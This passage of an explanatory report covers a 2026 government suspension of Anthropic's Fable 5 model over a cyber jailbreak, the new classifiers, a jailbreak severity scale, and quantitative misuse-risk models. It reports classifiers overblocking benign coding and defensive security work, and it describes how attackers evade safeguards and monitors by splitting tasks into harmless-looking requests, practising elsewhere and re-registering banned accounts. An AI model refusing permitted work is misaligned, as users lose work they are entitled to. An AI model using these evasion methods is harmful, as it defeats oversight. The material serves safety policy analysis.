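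Legislators also questioned how the department had reached its decision. In a letter dated 18 June and published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked for the decision's legal basis and the department's method of evaluating models. Senator Mark Warner, who supports some export controls on AI, asked whether the administration's hostility to Anthropic had influenced the decision. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one.

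### How Fable came back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't cover variations on the technique.

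According to Anthropic, researchers from US CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Anthropic's account gives no testing hours, methods or success rates, and doesn't mention any result that the safeguards had to achieve before the controls could end. If CAISI really thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the decision to suspend the model is also harder to explain.

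Lutnick's public statement was no more specific. He said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as an uneasy truce.

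### Why hacking is hard to separate from programming

A company can block most detailed questions about making nerve agents without inconveniencing many people. In cybersecurity, however, defenders look for the same flaws as attackers and often write the same code to prove that a flaw is real. Anthropic therefore trained Fable's classifiers to distinguish four categories of use, and published the categories after the model returned.

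| Category | Examples | What Fable's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, theft of data, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
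| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, repairing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow it, with some blocks by mistake |

The work in Amazon's report falls into three of these categories. Repairing a known flaw is benign, finding one that other models can find is low-risk dual use, and writing code to exploit it is high-risk dual use. Anthropic calls the episode a borderline case involving routine defensive work, but its list puts exploit development among the tasks Fable should block. Anthropic's better argument is that this exploit was easy enough for Haiku 4.5 to write.

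Some requests can't be categorized until Fable has answered them. When a programmer asks Fable to examine a file, the programmer may not know, and the classifier may be unable to detect, whether the file contains a simple mistake or a flaw that only Fable could find. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model. Several models may be able to find a flaw in December that was hard to find in June, and Anthropic would then want Fable to help find it.

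Anthropic deals with this uncertainty by using a safety margin, which means it knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless and allows only those that look clearly safe. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and classifies every reported jailbreak of Fable as one.

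A wide margin can be expensive because malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million coding requests are harmful. If widening the margin raises the share of harmful requests blocked from 90% to 99%, and the share of harmless requests blocked from 0.5% to 3%, it stops nine more harmful requests and about 25,000 more harmless ones. (These rates are invented, and Anthropic has not said how often the new classifier is wrong.)

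Users had already complained about the original margin. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, said Fable rejected innocuous tasks such as reading a blog post. Another researcher reported that the safeguards were triggered by a request to write secure code, which Anthropic classes as benign. At launch, Anthropic said more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, but that figure includes sessions from many people who never write code.

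The new classifier made the problem worse for programmers. Mercor, a company that runs its own AI benchmarks, tested Fable again after its return. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports a score of 54.8% on the company's software engineering benchmark, about 10 percentage points lower than in June. Opus 4.8, which answers blocked requests, scored 45.3%, so Fable lost roughly half its lead over that model. Fable's results on professional-services tasks hardly changed, which supports Mercor's view that the classifier caused the drop.

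The drop is surprisingly large. Opus would have had to take over about half of the tasks from start to finish to lower the score by 10 points, assuming those tasks were typical. The classifier may instead have interrupted many tasks partway through, or mostly affected the tasks on which Fable had the largest advantage. Either way, a programmer could lose much of the benefit of the stronger model even if the classifier blocked far fewer than half of all requests.

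During the suspension, Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the reported behaviour without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic did block the technique, but defenders were among the users affected. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complained that the new guardrails interfered with defensive work and sent it to weaker models.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

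Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. The top score, 4, goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
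- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

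The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total to one of five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is 0, the assessment stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and anyone can use it.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may never lower it. They might raise it when a narrow or unreliable jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or when the developer can't fix the weakness soon. This discretion corrects a problem with adding scores. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, but it could be far more dangerous in the hands of the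 person who found it.

The ban on lowering a level makes it harder for a company to explain away an embarrassing result. But the company may choose the scores that produce the minimum, and the draft doesn't require an outsider to check them.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. The vulnerability became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, when no other tool or model could, the capability gain and the severity would both have been large. If a jailbroken model found it today, the output would be essentially the same, but the jailbreak would get CJS-0 because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell and an attacker would gain nothing.

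This is a sensible way to measure what one jailbreak adds, but it makes each company's score depend on its competitors. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, its capabilities become widely available, and jailbreaks of every other model look less severe. All the companies could then report low scores even though attackers as a group had become much more dangerous.

Anthropic has not published a CJS level for Amazon's jailbreak. The capability gain was 0 by Anthropic's account of the evidence, which would make the level CJS-0, but it could be as high as 4 by the account in FOX Business. With the scale, both sides would have known what to measure, which might have shortened the argument. They would still have needed to agree on who would run the comparison and on which targets.

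While Fable was still offline, Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different scale for rating jailbreaks. It mostly overlaps with Anthropic's but also rates a jailbreak's depth. That rating would have suited UK AISI's result, because the attack worked in single exchanges before it worked over several steps. Hayum also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks and try them on other companies' models before the government decided how to respond. Officials could then have checked Anthropic's claim about weaker models themselves.

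### Narrow jailbreaks and the universal standard

Anthropic's claim before launch was compatible with the government's order. Testers looked mainly for a universal jailbreak and found none by Anthropic's definition, while the government acted on an attack that did much less.

A narrow jailbreak was almost certain to appear soon after launch. Bounty participants had found two in about 1,000 hours. If outsiders spent another 1,000 hours on Fable in its first days and succeeded at the same rate, the chance of at least one more would be about 86% (1 − e^(−2)). In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, the 339 people who passed at least one question spent an estimated 3,700 hours in a week, enough to find about seven at this rate. If any narrow jailbreak justified a suspension, hardly any popular model could stay on the market for a week.

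Under the universal standard, officials still lacked the information they needed about what narrow jailbreaks could do. This matters especially in hacking, where an attacker may need only one good exploit. Before launch, Anthropic could have checked whether weaker models could do the same tasks as the task-specific jailbreaks from its bounty. It made that comparison for Amazon's report only after the order. Publishing pre-launch results with the system card would have given officials a baseline for assessing new reports.

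Companies and outside researchers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator, a researcher known for jailbreaking AI models, published screenshots that he said showed a jailbreak of Fable. Townsend reported that an Anthropic spokesperson disputed this to SecurityWeek, saying that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or sophisticated cyberattacks. This definition includes severity, so a company that uses it can deny that a jailbreak happened when it means that the jailbreak did little harm. The CJS scale is clearer because assessors can record a harmless bypass as a level 0 jailbreak.

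By September 2026, Anthropic had begun to describe its results in terms of severity. In the system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". This measure addresses harm more directly than a count of universal jailbreaks, but it does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. UK AISI also had less opportunity to check the new generation's safety before release. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing, although it had let the institute test Mythos 5.

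## Turning test results into an estimate of misuse risk

A company that releases a model partly because testers took many hours to break its safeguards is assuming that real attackers would need at least as long, and that few would keep trying for that long. It is also assuming that it would ban most of those who did, or fix the weakness before they got all the help they needed, and that those who still got through would add little to the harm people could do anyway. The testers' hours are mainly evidence about how long real attackers would need.

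AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that companies could make transparent release decisions if they tied safeguard measurements to levels of risk. Without that link, a safeguard rating can mislead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rates products by the estimated cost of finding a reusable universal jailbreak and counts anything above $5,000 as strong. The ratings are useful for ranking products, but someone planning a mass-casualty attack might well be able to spend $6,000 to jailbreak a product rated strong.

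### Ten steps that must all succeed

In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to show how a defence that lets some harmful help through can still be strong. They assume that a harmful process has N steps, all of which must succeed, and that an attacker gets detailed help on each step with probability 0.6, a figure based on the best participant in their bounty.

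In the simplest model, a step succeeds only if the attacker gets detailed help. If safeguards block only 40% of requests and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so the safeguards would stop more than 99% of attackers. But this result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the simplest version | Calculation | Chance of completing ten steps |
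|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6¹⁰ | 0.6% |
| Partial help is enough half the time | 0.8¹⁰ | 11% |
| The attacker can retry each failed step once | 0.84¹⁰ | 17% |
| The attacker can retry each failed step twice | 0.936¹⁰ | 52% |
| Half of attackers get help on 90% of steps, the rest on 30% | (0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰) / 2 | 17% |
| Only three steps need the model's help | 0.6³ | 22% |
| A universal jailbreak gives detailed help every time | 1¹⁰ | 100% |

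Retries help only an attacker who can tell that a step has failed, which a novice often can't.

Success on different steps is correlated because a disguise that works for one question tends to work for the next, and because some attackers are more skilled than others. In the fifth row, the average attacker still gets help on 60% of steps, yet 17% of attackers finish, nearly all of them from the skilled half. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case of correlation because it works on every step, so it removes the protection however many steps there are.

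The full model in the appendix also allows for partial help. At each step, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail and otherwise gets half. Attackers complete 95% of steps with full detail and 50% with half, so the overall chance of completing a step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The chance of completing ten steps is then about 7%, compared with 60% for someone using an unguarded model. For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues report that the classifiers reduce the chance by a median factor of 100,000. Dividing the average chance without classifiers by the average chance with them gives a factor of about 36,000. This is a better guide to expected harm because it accounts for the few attackers who get detailed answers at most steps.

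The model also suggests that the quality of a jailbreak's answers can matter more than the number of questions it covers. An attacker with a universal jailbreak that always gave half the detail would succeed only 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰), compared with 7% for an attacker who gets full detail on six steps out of ten.

In an experiment described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 24 people with a science or technical background but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight also had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did not do significantly better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. The group using the model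 without safeguards did significantly better than both. Anthropic warns against assuming that every jailbreak degrades answers this much, and with eight people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and note that real steps depend on one another and vary in difficulty, and that people can recover from some mistakes by asking again. The researchers also think the 60% figure overstates what attackers could do, partly because it describes the best of more than a hundred participants.

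The model also uses the wrong baseline for measuring uplift. It compares a guarded product with an unguarded one, but uplift depends on the comparison with no product at all. In the model, an attacker who gets no useful help has a 5% chance at each step, or about one in ten trillion of completing all ten. By these figures, the guarded product would still raise the chance from practically nothing to 7%. The 5% is surely too low for many steps, because people can also use textbooks and search engines, but the model can't be used to estimate how much too low. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should measure uplift on people. Anthropic's trial did this for written plans by including a group that had only the internet.

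### From testers' hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from cases that rest on measures to control it. Once a model is capable enough to help an attacker, its developer can make only the second kind of case.

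The most detailed published example for misuse is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and co-authors from Redwood Research, UK AISI and elsewhere. It concerns an imaginary company and a novice attacker with less than $30,000. The company first asks red-teamers to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. It records how many requests each tester has fulfilled over time, which is more informative than the time to a first success.

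The method then estimates the yearly harm in three situations: without the product, with an unguarded version, and with the guarded version. The formula has the same form each time:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f(t)* describes how long people persist before giving up, and *p(t)* is the chance that someone who spends time *t* succeeds. Uplift is the harm with the guarded product minus the harm with no product.

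The formula represents safeguards as added time. Suppose a novice could usefully ask an unguarded model *Q* questions a day, and would spend *E(r)* days getting past the safeguards for *r* questions. The novice then needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to make the progress that would take *r/Q* days without safeguards.

In an example with invented numbers, twenty people a year try to carry out an attack that requires 60 answers from a model. At three answers a day, collecting them takes 20 days without safeguards, and safeguards add 40 days. Sixteen people would persist for 20 days but only four for 60, and anyone who gets all the answers has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.16 a year without safeguards and 0.04 with them. If it would be 0.02 with no AI product at all, the safeguards have cut the uplift from 0.14 to 0.02 successful attacks a year.

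Red-teaming cannot show how many people would persist for 60 days, and if the number is eight instead of four, the guarded product's uplift triples to 0.06.

| Input | Main source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| How long people would persist | Expert judgement |
| Damage per success | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unguarded model, and useful questions per day | Expert judgement, informed by tests of the model's abilities |
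| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Red-teaming, with the results extrapolated |
| Time lost to bans | A separate red team, plus expert judgement about illegal methods |

Even the inputs based on tests require extrapolating from test scores to real attacks. In a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, people using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% for their plans to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. All of them still made critical errors, so a score 2.5 times as high doesn't imply that an attack is 2.5 times as likely to succeed.

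The time needed to get past safeguards is the best-supported input to the estimate, and some evidence suggests that it keeps rising after an attacker has found a good strategy. According to Anthropic, the four people who passed all eight levels of its public challenge took an estimated 50 hours on average. Each took at least three hours to answer the last question, even though they had already passed the other seven levels and could check each attempt with the automated grader.

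Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They accept that some of its assumptions are false, such as that AI affects the risk only by saving time, but they think a company can choose values that err on the side of caution. For example, red-teamers may attempt the easiest requests first, while a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. A company that overestimates every input, however, will keep restricting products that are safe enough.

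The same calculation would need changes before it could be applied to hacking. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, or where the harm comes too quickly for the company to respond. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) instead measures uplift as the chance of a successful attack with AI divided by the chance without it. Its forecast of more successful attacks assumes that attackers can get access to the AI, and evidence about safeguards would have to inform that assumption.

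### What flags and bans add

Account bans are awkward to include in a red-teaming exercise because testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the accounts open, telling testers each time they would have been banned, and adding a penalty to their recorded time. To determine the size of the penalty, a second red team tries to get new accounts past the company's identity checks.

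The penalty depends at least as much on those checks as on the monitor. Suppose an attacker is flagged 60 times while developing a jailbreak, and the company bans an account after every ten flags. The six bans delay the attacker by 12 days if each replacement account takes two days to obtain, but by only half an hour if anyone with a new email address can return in five minutes. In the second case, a monitor that flagged twice as many attempts would increase the delay only to an hour.

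Attackers can also avoid most of the flags by practising on another company's product or on a model they run themselves, then turning to the real target only when the attack is nearly ready. This works less well if the target's classifiers behave differently from anything the attackers can practise on. Someone who copies a finished attack from the internet doesn't need to practise.

Attackers can also avoid detection by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests, as Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025). In a post about Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks resemble ordinary research. Experts are better able to do this because they know what legitimate work looks like.

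Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report has five case studies of dual-use biological research, and the company banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Fox Business describes the users as researchers, so these cases are little evidence about the novices whom most safety arguments focus on. We also can't calculate a detection rate from them, because we don't know how many users Anthropic missed. Five cases imply about five missed users if Anthropic catches half of such users, and about 95 if it catches one in twenty.

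### Why repair time matters

If a company assumes that people will find some jailbreaks, the risk depends on how long each one keeps working. The share of time in which a public jailbreak is available is roughly

(days to notice + days to repair) / days between new public jailbreaks

Suppose a new jailbreak appears every 60 days, and the company takes two days to notice it and four to fix it. A working jailbreak is then available 10% of the time. If the fix takes 24 days, the share rises to 43%. Halving the total response time reduces this share as much as halving the rate of new jailbreaks, and it may be easier.

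In May 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer, which is at most 73 days a year. The company considered this tolerable because it expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because most jailbreaks make the answers worse.

The risk estimate depends heavily on whether attackers could save up their questions. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so a jailbreak that works for six days yields only 18 useful answers. But someone who had prepared 60 questions could ask them all in one afternoon. They would have trouble with follow-up questions, since a novice can't predict everything that will go wrong in a laboratory. Anthropic believes sustained advice would help far more than a single session, but says it can't be confident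 that a short session would be insufficient.

Anthropic's evidence on repair is promising but limited. The company divided about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 bounty by date and trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier attacks. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false alarm rate on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Like the earlier replay of bounty attacks, the test doesn't show how well the repair would withstand someone adapting to it. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation took an hour or two, although putting a new classifier into service could take days. Anthropic expected that fixing problems that required a new kind of defence would take weeks or months.

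By February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since it had introduced the classifiers in May 2025, which was better than it had forecast. But it had been slow to fix jailbreaks reported privately, and it was still working on the latest fix. In 2025 it had listed offline monitoring as a possible way to discover jailbreaks already in use, but it had given this monitoring less priority because the results were not actionable enough. The company still had its bug bounty, outside red-teamers, and contractors who watched forums and black markets, but an attacker who kept a jailbreak private could avoid all three.

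Clymer and colleagues estimate how long a company can take to respond to a universal jailbreak by simulating the sudden appearance of one. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, because misuse attempts already under way need time to benefit from the jailbreak. A company that kept a promise to repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month would therefore act in time. However, the three-month figure depends on the example's inputs, and Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary. A one-month response would be much too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

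### How the companies justify their releases

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a full calculation of this kind for a real product. In the same month that Clymer and colleagues published theirs, Anthropic wrote that it could not make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe. It instead set itself the qualitative standard of identifying the most likely routes to harm and putting significant obstacles in the way. It judged that it had met this standard, mainly because its classifiers had made universal jailbreaks much harder to find.

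This avoids false precision, but it leaves open how large an obstacle has to be. Some of the evidence also came from systems other than the one being released. Anthropic cited the 2024 bounty and the 2025 public challenge, but acknowledged that the classifiers it was releasing were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, either of which could make them weaker. To compare the new system with the old one, it replayed successful attacks from the bounty on both. The new system blocked 98.3% of them and the old one blocked 93.1%.

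More red-teaming can't correct every mistake in such a judgement. Anthropic later raised its February 2026 risk estimate because it had overlooked its contractor platforms, and more hours of testing on the main product would not have revealed the gap.

OpenAI's arguments have changed with the evidence. For GPT-5 in 2025, it relied on its monitor and on having time to catch an attacker. For GPT-5.6 in 2026, after UK AISI had repeatedly broken the safeguards, it put more weight on how little an attacker could do with the model afterwards. In the formula, this shifts the emphasis from the time needed to get past the safeguards to the chance that an attack would succeed. The newer argument can be sound, but expert hours aren't evidence for or against it.

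Critics object that the companies set the standard, judge the evidence and can revise both. Shakeel Hashim made this kind of complaint about GPT-5.5. The dispute over Anthropic has been about thresholds. The Next Web reported that the company's threshold for novel biological weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, but by August 2026 covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift to such attackers but don't meet the new threshold.

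The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording considers only one way AI could help. He praises Anthropic for disclosing so much and thinks its release decisions have been good so far, but he now expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold that its model crosses in a seemingly harmless way. He also complains that Anthropic concedes several of his objections in the report without changing its conclusions.

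Mowshowitz wants the next report to have an external review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one but had not done so for the August report. Outside reviewers can disagree with Anthropic. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's section on automated AI research, a separate subject from misuse, and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion.
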